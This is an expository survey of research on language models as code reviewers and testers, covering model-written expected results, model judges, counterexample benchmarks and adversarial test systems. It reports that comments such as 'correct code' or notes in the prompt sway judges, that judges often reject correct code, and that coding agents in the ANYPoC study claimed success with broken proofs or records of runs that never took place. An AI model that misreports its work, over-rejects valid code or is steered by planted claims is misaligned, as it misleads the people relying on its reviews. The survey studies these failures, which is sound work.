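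The models may not have been relying on memory. A program that reads a number n and then stops one string short appears to contain a common programming mistake, and a model could infer the intended behaviour from the rest of the code. The distinction matters for code review because memory would help only with familiar programs, while inferring a program's purpose would also help with new ones. Testing models on newly written programs could separate the two explanations.

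### How far does the specification help?

If code misleads models about expected results, an obvious remedy is to hide the code and have the model work out the results from the specification. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tried this on 6,066 faults in programs written by the five models from the 2026 study of coding before testing. They chose faults that at most a quarter of the available tests triggered.

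At first, the models wrote complete tests in the usual way. The researchers selected test suites from these to cover as much of the code as possible. On average, the suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%, because the tests' expected results were wrong.

The researchers then took the tests that triggered a fault, removed the expected results, and asked the model to write new ones from the task description without seeing the program. This made the task much easier, because the model was given inputs already known to trigger the fault. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. Most improvements were much smaller. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks, detection rose only from 2.4% to 4%.

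The 28.6% is a share of all the faults, including those that no test triggered. GPT-5-mini's suites had triggered 77% of the faults on BigCodeBench, so even with the new expected results, they exposed only about 37% of the faults they triggered.

The improvement appeared only in suites that the researchers had selected for catching mutants. Detection did not change in suites selected for code coverage, which is puzzling because better expected results should help wherever an input triggers a fault. Hamidi and colleagues point out that they replaced only the expected results and left the inputs as they were, but that was true of all the suites. The 30% limit therefore needs confirmation from another experiment.

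There are plausible reasons for a low limit, however. The model has to work out the result without running anything, which is hard for tasks that involve several steps or an external library. The description may be ambiguous. The faults also come from models that had read a description of the same task, so a model that misread a sentence when writing the program may misread it again when writing the test, even if the code is hidden.

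A small study by Ma and Eisty (2026), *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had more encouraging results. They took ten real bugs from one Java project and wrote a plain-language requirement for each, based on how the developers had fixed it. Five models saw the requirement and the method's name and signature, but no source code or examples. The models wrote code to calculate the right answer for any input, rather than a single expected value, so the method's output could be compared with that of the new code.

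The researchers wrote an oracle for each requirement. On average, DeepSeek-V3's code agreed with the oracle on 89% of test cases, while code from the weakest model, Mistral-7B, agreed on 66%. For four of the five models, the code agreed more closely with the researchers' oracle than with the actual program, as one would hope when a model has only the requirement. Results varied widely between bugs. All five models handled a time-zone rule perfectly, but none did well on a rule that required counting a number's digits.

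The 89% is not comparable with the 28.6% in the other study, because it is a share of test cases, many of which may be easy, whereas Hamidi and colleagues counted difficult faults. Ma and Eisty had also seen each fix before they wrote the requirement, so they knew which behaviour to describe. A specification written before anyone knew about the bug might well leave that behaviour out. Still, asking for code has a practical advantage, because the computer does the calculation and the model only has to get the rule right.

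### When copying the code is right

One objection is that regression tests are supposed to copy current behaviour. If the program is correct, its output is the best available source of expected results, and a test that contradicts it is wrong. In old, widely used code, even odd behaviour may be worth recording because other programs may depend on it.

The evidence supports this reply when the code is mature. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models wrote the best tests when given both correct code and a description. They conclude that models are better suited to protecting mature code than to testing new code, where their tests are more likely to treat existing mistakes as correct. In a 2024 experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues also found that expected results written by models caught slightly more mutants than those of EvoSuite, an established tool that records a program's behaviour,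 in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The reply is much weaker for a pull request, because new code has no established behaviour to protect. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the behaviour that the test enforced was not in the earlier code.

A reviewer may also mistake such tests for evidence that the change is correct. If a tool keeps only the tests that pass, all of them will pass whether the code is right or wrong. In the earlier calculation, q is then 0, so the result should not change the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault. The tests that failed, which the tool rewrote or deleted, are more informative, but the reviewer usually doesn't see them.

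Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check the expected values in generated tests against the specification or the pull request description. The specification is safer, since whoever made the change usually wrote the description too.

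## Do model reviewers accept what they are told about a solution?

A language model can also review code by reading the task and the code and giving a verdict, without writing or running any tests. It then also reads whatever the author has added, such as comments, variable names or a claim that the code is correct. Several experiments have kept the code fixed and varied only these extras, and the verdicts often moved by 10 percentage points or more. Models also reject correct code, and some prompts make this much worse.

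### How a model judge works

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) use a typical prompt. They tell the model to act as a senior software engineer, give it the requirement and the code, and ask, "Does the code satisfy the requirement? Answer only with YES or NO." Other prompts have the model choose the better of two solutions.

A judge can go wrong in two ways. The *false acceptance* rate is the share of faulty programs that it accepts, and the *false rejection* rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that accepts everything never rejects a correct program. A judge that ignored the code and accepted a share p of all programs would have a false acceptance rate of p and a false rejection rate of 1 − p, which add up to 100% whatever p is. A verdict is therefore informative only if the two rates add up to less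 than 100%. (The total can also change somewhat when a judge merely becomes stricter, so small differences in it mean little.)

### Comments, names and claims of correctness

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected solutions submitted to beginners' contests on the programming site AtCoder. They used 200 problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They removed all comments, then made changes that do not affect what a program does, such as adding a comment or renaming the variables. Six models judged every version, reasoning step by step before answering.

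The table gives the results for four of the judges on Python programs. Each cell shows false acceptance, then false rejection.

| Judge | No comment | "Correct code" | Wrong description of the task | Author is a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% / 15% | 49% / 8% | 18% / 40% | 29% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% / 20% | 48% / 12% | 24% / 31% | 32% / 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% / 36% | 35% / 17% | 15% / 51% | 13% / 47% |
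| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% / 51% | 42% / 17% | 7% / 76% | 15% / 51% |

A comment reading "correct code" at the top of a program made every judge more lenient towards both correct and faulty programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly twice as many faulty programs and rejected half as many correct ones, so its two error rates added up to 55% without the comment and 52% with it. Llama made fewer mistakes overall with the comment, because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs. The comment made Llama less strict but could not have helped it tell good code from bad, since both kinds carried it.

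Not every favourable remark had much effect on the judges. A comment implying that an expert had written the code changed these four judges' rates on Python by at most 3.3 points.

Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect on correct code. They raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 15% to 40%, even though the prompt still included the real task description. This looks like the mistake of treating the author's note as the standard. With the second-largest-value program, that mistake leads a judge to accept faulty code, but the comments in this experiment matched neither the task nor the code, so a judge who adopted them would reject correct and faulty programs alike. Moon and colleagues did not test comments that accurately describe a faulty program, although authors are more likely to write those. A judge could also fairly object to a comment that contradicts the code, but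 the judges had to decide only whether the code was correct.

Some changes that make no claim also affected the judges. Replacing the variable names with 24 random letters made judges more lenient in 80% of the comparisons, though human readers would probably find such code harder to follow. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's false acceptances from 37% to 53%. The extra functions also made the programs several times longer, so length alone may explain the increase.

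Moon and colleagues then had Gemini produce test cases before judging. This helped a little, as the comment "correct code" raised false acceptance by 7 points instead of 12. But Gemini also became stricter in general, and its false rejection rate for uncommented programs rose from 20% to 36%.

### Notes about two competing solutions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) put the claims in the judge's prompt rather than in the code. The judges were told to work out their own answer to a task before choosing between a good answer and a bad one, labelled A and B. The 5,352 pairs of answers covered programs, repairs of faulty programs, and tests. The researchers tried eleven short notes about the answers, including one that describes A as a refined revision edited for correctness and B as the original draft.

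Two of the three judges were tested with each note both when the right answer was A and when it was B. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code, chose A when both answers were programs.

| Description of A compared with B | Chose A when A was right | Chose A when B was right |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 61% | 56% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| Refined version of B | 87% | 83% |
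| More confident tone | 93% | 92% |
| Longer and more detailed | 30% | 28% |

Given the note about tone, the judge chose A about 92% of the time, whether or not A was right. If the note had been tested only on cases where A was right, it would have appeared to raise the judge's accuracy from 61% to 93%.

This judge was barely better than guessing without a note, so it had little basis for its choice other than the note. Notes had less effect on Qwen3-4B, which distinguished the programs much better. The "refined version" note made it choose A 9 or 10 percentage points more often, again regardless of which answer was right. That result is less certain because the general-purpose Qwen model gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs.

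The third judge was a GPT model from OpenAI. The "refined version" note raised its accuracy on hard repairs from 66% to 84% but made almost no difference on easy ones, where it was already right 97% of the time. That fits the idea that notes matter most when the code doesn't make the right answer clear. But the researchers ran this judge only with the right answer as A, so they could not tell whether its judgement had improved or it just preferred A more strongly. Another flattering note, which credited A to a "well-known model", cut the GPT judge's accuracy on tests from 77% to 63%.

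### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen tested the judges on more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. Besides the yes-or-no prompt, they used one that also asks for an explanation and another that asks for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer is no. The table shows how often five models rejected correct programs from MBPP, the largest of the three collections.

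| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 61% | 48% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 92% | 88% |

False acceptance on the same tasks never exceeded about 11%, so these judges were far more likely to reject correct code than to accept incorrect code. The prompt that asks for a fix made all five stricter than the yes-or-no prompt did. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects and made Mistral more lenient.

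GPT-4o changed the most. With the yes-or-no prompt, it accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones. It therefore wrongly rejected about 14 more correct programs for each additional fault it caught. Half of the programs in the experiment were faulty, and this ratio would be higher if faults were rarer. If one program in ten were faulty, about 23% of GPT-4o's rejections would be justified with the yes-or-no prompt and only 11% with the longest prompt.

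Both longer prompts ask for the verdict first, so GPT-4o had already made these mistakes before it wrote any explanation. The request for an explanation must have changed its answer. Perhaps asking for further work only after a "no" makes "no" seem like the expected answer. A prompt that asks for reasoning before the verdict might work better. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, GPT-4o reasoned first and rejected only 15% of correct Python programs, although the tasks were different.

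Of 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting a correct program, 48% alleged a logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that is not in the task, 13% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some rejections may be more reasonable than they look, since Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description can have several plausible readings and the reference program follows only one.

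When models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. These figures probably understate how well the models understood the bugs. In one example, a loop stops when a number reaches 12 instead of running until no digits are left. The model pointed to that condition, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the bug was officially labeled a wrong value.

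Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the fixes that the models proposed. If the original program and the modified one both passed the tests and gave the same outputs, they treated the fix as unnecessary and changed the verdict to "yes". On MBPP, the five models' average false rejection rate fell from 69% to 29%. But the procedure used the benchmark's own tests, and a reviewer with such tests would have less need for a model judge.

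### Does it help to tell a model to be critical?

None of these experiments tested a bare instruction to be critical. The closest evidence comes from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or contained a security vulnerability. The researchers kept the code the same and changed either the wording of the task, the description of the author, or the verdict of an earlier check. Each had a reassuring and an alarming version. For example, a reassuring task asks the model to verify that the code meets security standards, and an alarming one asks it to identify threats.

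All eight models were affected. The average difference between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33% for the wording of the task, 24% for an earlier verdict and 18% for the author. Some models reacted to the author or the earlier verdict in the opposite direction from the one expected. Alarming versions led models to flag more of the vulnerable code, but false alarms rose by nearly as much. Models often changed their verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the vulnerability. The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. An earlier verdict of "vulnerable" gives a reviewer nothing specific to look for, unlike the comment about a null parameter that helped human reviewers find a second bug of the same type.

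Simply telling a model to be critical will therefore probably make it reject more code without making it much better at identifying faulty code. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty and the instruction raises the rejection rate by 20 percentage points for faulty and correct programs alike. The model then catches two more faulty programs and raises 18 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile where a missed fault would do far more harm than nine needless investigations. In most reviews it would waste people's time, and they might start to ignore the model's warnings.

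Testing the instruction only on programs with known bugs can also make it look more successful than it is, so a team needs to include correct programs as well. Jin and Chen suggest making the model cite the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete counterexample that someone else could check.

### Is a model worse at judging solutions like its own?

A model that reviews its own program may approve its own mistakes. Labelling a solution as the model's own seems to matter little. When a note from Zhao and colleagues attributed solution A to the judge's own model family, accuracy in choosing between programs changed by less than 3 points for all three judges. Whether the solution really resembles the judge's own work seems to matter more.

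Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, none of which involved programming. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured how much a judge would help if the solver kept producing answers until the judge accepted one. They defined the *verifier gain* as

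gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are correct, 13 points more than without the judge. If the judge accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the gain would fall to about 3 points.

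Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and tended to be largest across families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the wording of two models' solutions, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the models came from different families.

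They describe this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but similar models may also share the same misunderstandings. Strong models may also gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so they had probably already corrected the mistakes they could notice.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides evidence from code and much newer models. Ten models each contributed 109 faulty implementations that they had submitted as finished, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told who had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests, and nearly all did, so they had more evidence than the judges in the other experiments.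 The table shows five of these reviewers.

| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra's two error rates add up to 99%, so it was almost as likely to accept faulty code as correct code. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct implementation and rejected the faulty one in only 19% of pairs.

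These faults were unusually hard to find because the models that made them had already tested their work and treated it as finished. Some of the specifications may also have been unclear, and a reviewer could reasonably accept code that fails on a detail the specification leaves open. Two models that tried to write the code from the specifications alone never succeeded on about a fifth of them. However, three models had checked every specification against the hidden tests used to judge which implementations were correct.

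The three GPT reviewers were much more lenient with their own code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. But they also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, 14% to 34% compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. The two differences are about the same size, so these reviewers were not much worse at judging their own code than other models' code. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller preference for its own code, and four of the ten reviewers showed no clear preference.

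Choosing a reviewer from another model family is still a sensible precaution, but for code it seems to help less than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. A GPT model reviewing another model's code misses fewer faults than it would in its own, but it also rejects about half of the correct code. Most of the other reviewers accept nearly everything, whoever wrote it. The type of problem may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, including Sudoku, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A judge can check a Sudoku solution by looking at one completed grid, but a correct program must work on every legal input.

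## Can models find a counterexample when asked for one?

A counterexample is easier to check than a bare verdict of "correct" or "wrong", because anyone with an input validator and a correct program can test it. In early 2025, models could rarely find counterexamples to subtly wrong programs. They have since become much better at it, at least for programming-contest problems.

### The REFUTE benchmark

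Sinha and colleagues published the benchmark REFUTE in February 2025. In each of its 324 tasks, a model is given a contest problem and a faulty program and has to write a script that prints a counterexample. Unlike a test writer, the model does not have to supply the right answer for its input, because the researchers have a correct program to compare with.

The researchers chose programs that were hard to break. They preferred submissions that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and then those that had passed many tests before failing. They also had a model write random test generators from the problem statements alone. These generators broke 58 of 403 faulty programs within a minute, and the researchers discarded those 58.

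| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Programs broken | Broken with the correct program in the prompt | Broken by a search that ran the correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 49% | 8.6% | 9.3% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 4.6% | 2.2% | not tested |

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, even when its prompt included worked examples. Sinha and colleagues conclude that refuting a wrong solution can be harder for a model than producing a right one.

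The comparison is not quite fair, however. The first column is estimated from each model's contest rating and covers problems that were not selected for difficulty, whereas the faulty programs were among the hardest to break that the researchers could find. The gap would have been smaller with randomly chosen faulty programs. The results still show that a model that can solve many problems may miss most of the subtle faults in other people's solutions.

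Adding the correct program to the prompt made little difference. The program showed the model a correct method, but the model still had to find an input on which the two programs differ. The correct program helped more when a script could run it. In the last column, the model wrote a generator of random inputs, and a script ran both programs until their outputs differed. DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples to 15% of the programs this way, the highest rate in the study, although it could solve only about 11% of the problems.

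Without the correct program, the models had to write a slow but simple solution of their own to compare with. DeepSeek-V3 then succeeded only 4% of the time. On average, 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample, usually because the model's own solution was wrong and made a correct output look like a failure.

### Faults that the standard tests missed

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, built a larger benchmark, UOJ-Bench, from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese programming site. Users of the site can "hack" a program that has passed every test by submitting an input it gets wrong. The site adds the input from each successful hack to the problem's tests and rejudges all previously accepted programs.

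The hard part of the benchmark contains 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input a user found. The faults include wrong answers, crashes and excessive running times on some inputs. The models were told in the prompt that each program was buggy. In a single attempt, Gemini 3 Pro found a failing input for 44% of the programs, GPT-5 for 38% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 9%.

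Repeated attempts helped a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of a sample of 100 programs when it had up to 100 attempts at each. If every program had a 44% chance of breaking at each attempt, five attempts would have broken about 95% of them, and 100 attempts would have broken practically all of them. The seven unbroken programs suggest that some faults are far harder to find than others. Xu and colleagues inspected failures of this kind and found that most needed a very specific input, or involved programs that made random choices, which even expert programmers would struggle to break.

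In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same programs in October 2026. Their task was harder in one respect, because the models were not told whether a program was faulty. Each model had to give a verdict, explain any fault it suspected and supply a script that prints a counterexample. GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 77% of the hard programs in one attempt and without running any code, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for the open model GLM-5.2. GPT-OSS-120B scored 20% in both studies, so the two sets of results seem comparable.

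Companies have released stronger models since, so these rates probably understate what is possible now. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 1,600 tokens per hard program, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 54,000. But GPT-5.5 wrote only about 11,000 and broke more programs than either.

Models can also find faults that nobody knew about. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that still passed every test on the site, including the inputs from earlier hacks. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them. The researchers took more programs from problems that users had often hacked, so this figure does not estimate how many accepted programs are wrong. The result does show that a model can add useful tests to a collection that expert programmers have been trying to improve for years.

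Cost was an obstacle to doing this routinely. Xu and colleagues estimated that heavy repeated sampling would cost about $1 per submission, or $100,000 a year for the whole site, compared with less than $500 for running ordinary tests. A single GPT-5.5 attempt in the later study cost about $0.29 in output tokens.

These results look much better than those of Cuadron and Gupta, whose best reviewer judged only 19% of its pairs correctly even though several of their models were newer. Surviving earlier tests can't fully explain the gap, because the UOJ programs had done that too. Some of Cuadron and Gupta's specifications may have been unclear, whereas a contest problem states its constraints precisely and has an official solution. A model can hardly find a counterexample if it can't tell which inputs are legal or what the result should be.

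### How solving and refuting are related

On UOJ-Bench, the same models solved problems and found counterexamples to faulty programs, so Xu and colleagues could compare the two abilities. Gemini 3 Pro broke 60% of the hard faulty programs for problems it had solved itself and 30% of those for problems it had not. Some of this difference may arise because the problems it solved were easier in general. Still, the model failed to break 40% of the programs even when it had solved the problem, and it broke some without having solved it.

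Repairing a program is also a different skill from finding a counterexample to it. Gemini tried to do both for 216 faulty programs. It succeeded at both for 62, found a counterexample for 37 that it could not repair, and repaired 42 for which it could not find a counterexample.

A model can fix a familiar mistake without finding an input that triggers it. In many programming languages, for instance, the remainder `(a - b) % m` can be negative when `a` is smaller than `b`, and programmers commonly add `m` to prevent this. A model may make that change because the pattern is familiar, even if it cannot construct an input that makes `a` smaller than `b` at that line. The model would be right to flag the line, but a reviewer who requires a counterexample would dismiss the warning.

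### Why verdicts are a poor measure

A benchmark of only faulty programs cannot measure how well a judge tells faulty programs from correct ones. Suppose three judges review 100 faulty programs and 100 correct ones. The first always answers "wrong". The second ignores the code and answers "wrong" 80% of the time. The third answers "wrong" only when it has found a working counterexample, and it finds one for 60 of the faulty programs.

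| Judge | Right verdicts on faulty programs | Right verdicts on correct programs | Overall accuracy | Faulty programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| "Wrong" 80% of the time | 80 | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| "Wrong" only with a counterexample | 60 | 100 | 80% | 60 |

On the faulty programs alone, the useless judge ranks first and the useful one last. Adding correct programs reverses the order, because calling every program faulty now loses as many points as it gains. Counting only working counterexamples also shows the weakness of the first two judges, even on the faulty programs. But a counterexample score doesn't measure how a judge treats correct code, so a good benchmark needs to test both.

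Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, called 88% of the hard UOJ programs wrong but found counterexamples for only 11% of them. When Deng and colleagues let it run code, it found counterexamples for 31%, but only 67% of its verdicts were right. The tools lowered the model's verdict accuracy even though they helped it find almost three times as many faults.

Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to measure both abilities, using the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. It contains 900 programs written by people and language models, a third of them correct. On the harder problems, Qwen3.6-35B without tools gave the right verdict 65% of the time, slightly less than the 67% it would have scored by rejecting everything. It accepted only about a quarter of the correct programs.

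The same weakness can spoil training. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from a numerical reward for each. Faulty programs made up 85% of the training set. In a trial run that rewarded only the right verdict, the reward rose steadily, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also almost stopped testing, as its tool use fell from about five times per program to less than once.

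For the final version, Arbiter, the researchers tied most of the reward to evidence. On a faulty program, Arbiter earned 0.05 points for the right verdict, 0.05 for a script that ran, 0.10 for a legal input, 0.75 for an input that broke the program, and 0.05 for the right type of failure. Accepting a correct program earned the full point, since no single input can prove a program correct.

After training, the model found counterexamples for 63% of the faulty programs across UOJ-Bench and USACO-Judge, up from 41% with the same tools before training. Its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge rose from 71% to 87%. Because the reward was asymmetric, the model could still earn a point by guessing that a program was correct, but most of the training programs were faulty, so that guess would seldom have been right.

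### Systems built to attack programs

Several other systems specialise in attack. They differ in whether the model must also know the right answer for the input it chooses.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built a system that attacks contest programs without special training. It first tests its judging tools. A model tries to get illegal inputs past the validator, and also gives it unusual but legal inputs that it might wrongly reject. The system then does much the same with the checker, the program that decides whether an output is right. These precautions are worthwhile because only 71% of the test cases in CodeContests, a well-known collection of contest problems, satisfied the problems' own constraints.

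The model then reads the target program, runs it on small inputs to test its suspicions, and writes code that generates larger inputs meant to make it fail. The targets were programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but were officially wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 found failing inputs for 65% of them, but only 24% with its thinking mode off.

With GPT-5-mini, the full system broke 51%. Removing the step that analyses the target reduced this by less than two percentage points, and removing feedback on failed attempts reduced it to 47%. Feedback seems to help mainly by correcting invalid inputs. In REFUTE, 45 of DeepSeek-R1's inputs were invalid when it answered directly, and none were when it could run code. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-OSS-120B broke about as many programs in ten independent attempts as in ten rounds with feedback.

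Shi and colleagues added the successful attacks to the tests in CodeContests+, an improved version of the same collection. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from about 85% to 96%, while the share of correct programs they accepted hardly changed. Some of the gain probably arose because the researchers had designed the new inputs to break wrong submissions from that collection. The added tests had a smaller effect on programs newly written by models, lowering the share that passed by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

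A test needs an expected output as well as an input, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a model to write both. The model reads a problem and a faulty program, then writes an input and the output that a correct program should give. It earns one reward if that output is right, and a second if the output is right and the faulty program fails the test. A false counterexample therefore earns neither reward.

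The training also uses a second, adversarial model, which writes many solutions to the same problem. The system looks for a solution that passes the new test but fails the full set of tests. The test writer then has to write a test that this solution fails, so the faults get harder to find as the test writer improves.

The trained seven-billion-parameter model wrote a correct, fault-revealing test for 37% of the faulty programs, compared with 16% for UTGen, an earlier specialised model, and 14% for the untrained model. A version trained with the rewards but without the adversary reached 34%, so most of the improvement came from the rewards. These percentages cannot be compared with those from UOJ-Bench, where a model does not have to work out the answer.

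A further experiment by Li and colleagues shows that finding a counterexample is harder when the model must also supply the correct output. When they rewarded inputs that would expose the fault if someone else supplied the right answer, 63% of the inputs did so, but only 45% of the model's expected outputs were right. When they rewarded only complete, successful tests, 48% of the inputs exposed the fault and 68% of the expected outputs were right. Both versions wrote correct, fault-revealing tests for about 30% of the programs. The inputs most likely to break a program were often unusual cases whose answers were also hard for the model to work out.

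A third system, *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), runs an attacker while another model, the solver, is still looking for a solution. It starts from a problem with at most five public tests. The solver explores different lines of reasoning by Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have worked well so far. Programs that pass the public tests enter a shared pool, and the attacker searches for inputs on which their outputs differ.

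No correct program is available at this stage, so the attacker is rewarded for the disagreement itself. The system then prompts a language model to read the problem and choose the right output, which turns the input into a test. The solver is penalized for any reasoning that led to a program that fails the test. Later programs must pass all the accumulated tests to enter the pool.

With a small Qwen3 model, this method solved 50% of the problems in the APPS collection, compared with 44% for the best rival search method. On the TACO collection, it solved 38%, compared with 35% for the best rival. When the attacker could not read the solver's programs, the APPS score fell to 46%. Reading the code misled the models that had to predict expected results, but an attacker that only chooses inputs can use the code to find a weak point.

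Because the method compares similar programs, it cannot find a fault that all the candidates share. It also produces false counterexamples, because the model that judges which output is right can be wrong. About 80% of the method's tests on TACO were valid, compared with 38% when the researchers used the most common output in the pool.

Overall, the new tests caught 57% of the faulty programs that had passed the public tests, but also rejected 16% of the correct ones. The experiment had similar numbers of faulty and correct programs, so 79% of the programs that failed the new tests were faulty. If only one program in ten were faulty, that share would fall to 28% at the same error rates.

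### Disproving mathematical statements

Counterexamples to mathematical claims can be checked without a reference solution. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and prove them correct in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof.

The researchers made the training problems from theorems. Given a theorem of the form "if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)", they removed one condition, say H₁, and asked for an x that satisfies H₂ but not C. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime. Without the condition "greater than 2", the statement becomes "no even number is prime", and 2 is a counterexample.

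Any counterexample must violate the removed condition, H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The researchers therefore gave a model part of the reward for proving that H₁ fails, even when it could not yet prove that H₂ holds and C does not. This partial result does not disprove the statement. For example, the number 1 also violates "greater than 2", but it is not even. Still, the partial reward let the model learn from problems on which it would otherwise have earned nothing.

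This method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. Some may have no solution, because a theorem can remain true without a condition that its usual proof relies on. On three new benchmarks, the trained model's first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest other model's.

A proof in Lean shows that the example meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion, but not that the Lean statement matches the original claim. One of the three benchmarks therefore uses counterexamples to check translations into Lean. If a translator leaves out a condition that the original claim relied on, the formal statement may be false, and a counterexample will reveal the omission.

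### Does demanding evidence reduce false alarms?

Jin and Chen suggest that a judge should back its objections with a concrete counterexample. A strict version would reject a program only if the counterexample works. We can work out what this rule would do from the results on the harder USACO-Judge problems.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected, by verdict | Faulty programs accepted, by verdict | Correct programs rejected, counterexample required | Faulty programs accepted, counterexample required |
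|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Arbiter | 33% | 7% | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 75% | about 15% | 0% | 78% |

The rule is clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.5, since it removes every false rejection and lets through only about four more faulty programs in every hundred. It also removes the false rejections for the untrained Qwen model, but only by making it accept most of the faulty code. The rule therefore suits a judge that is already good at finding counterexamples.

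The zeros in the table depend on the validator and the official solution being right. Deng and colleagues found two submissions that had passed the official USACO tests but failed on a legal input that Arbiter produced, so a submission labeled "correct" in such a benchmark may have a fault that nobody has found yet. Official solutions can also be wrong. When a new test on the Universal Online Judge breaks one, the site's administrators have to investigate the test and the problem.

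Outside contests, there is usually no official solution to compare with. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies bug reports that language models wrote about large programs such as Firefox, Chromium and SQLite. Its system requires a *proof of concept* for each report, such as a script, a series of commands or a specially made input that triggers the alleged bug.

Requiring a proof is not enough if the same model decides whether it has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary coding agents tended to declare success, sometimes with proofs that did not work or records of runs that had never taken place. AnyPoC therefore divides the work among several agents:

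1. An analyst checks the report's factual claims against the code and its documentation.
2. A generator writes the proof, runs it and saves the results.
3. A separate checker runs the proof again and decides whether the results demonstrate the bug.

The analyst can reject a report at the first step, before anyone writes a proof. One report claimed that a program made an unsafe call when it copied zero bytes from a null pointer. The analyst compared two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed, and correctly rejected the report.

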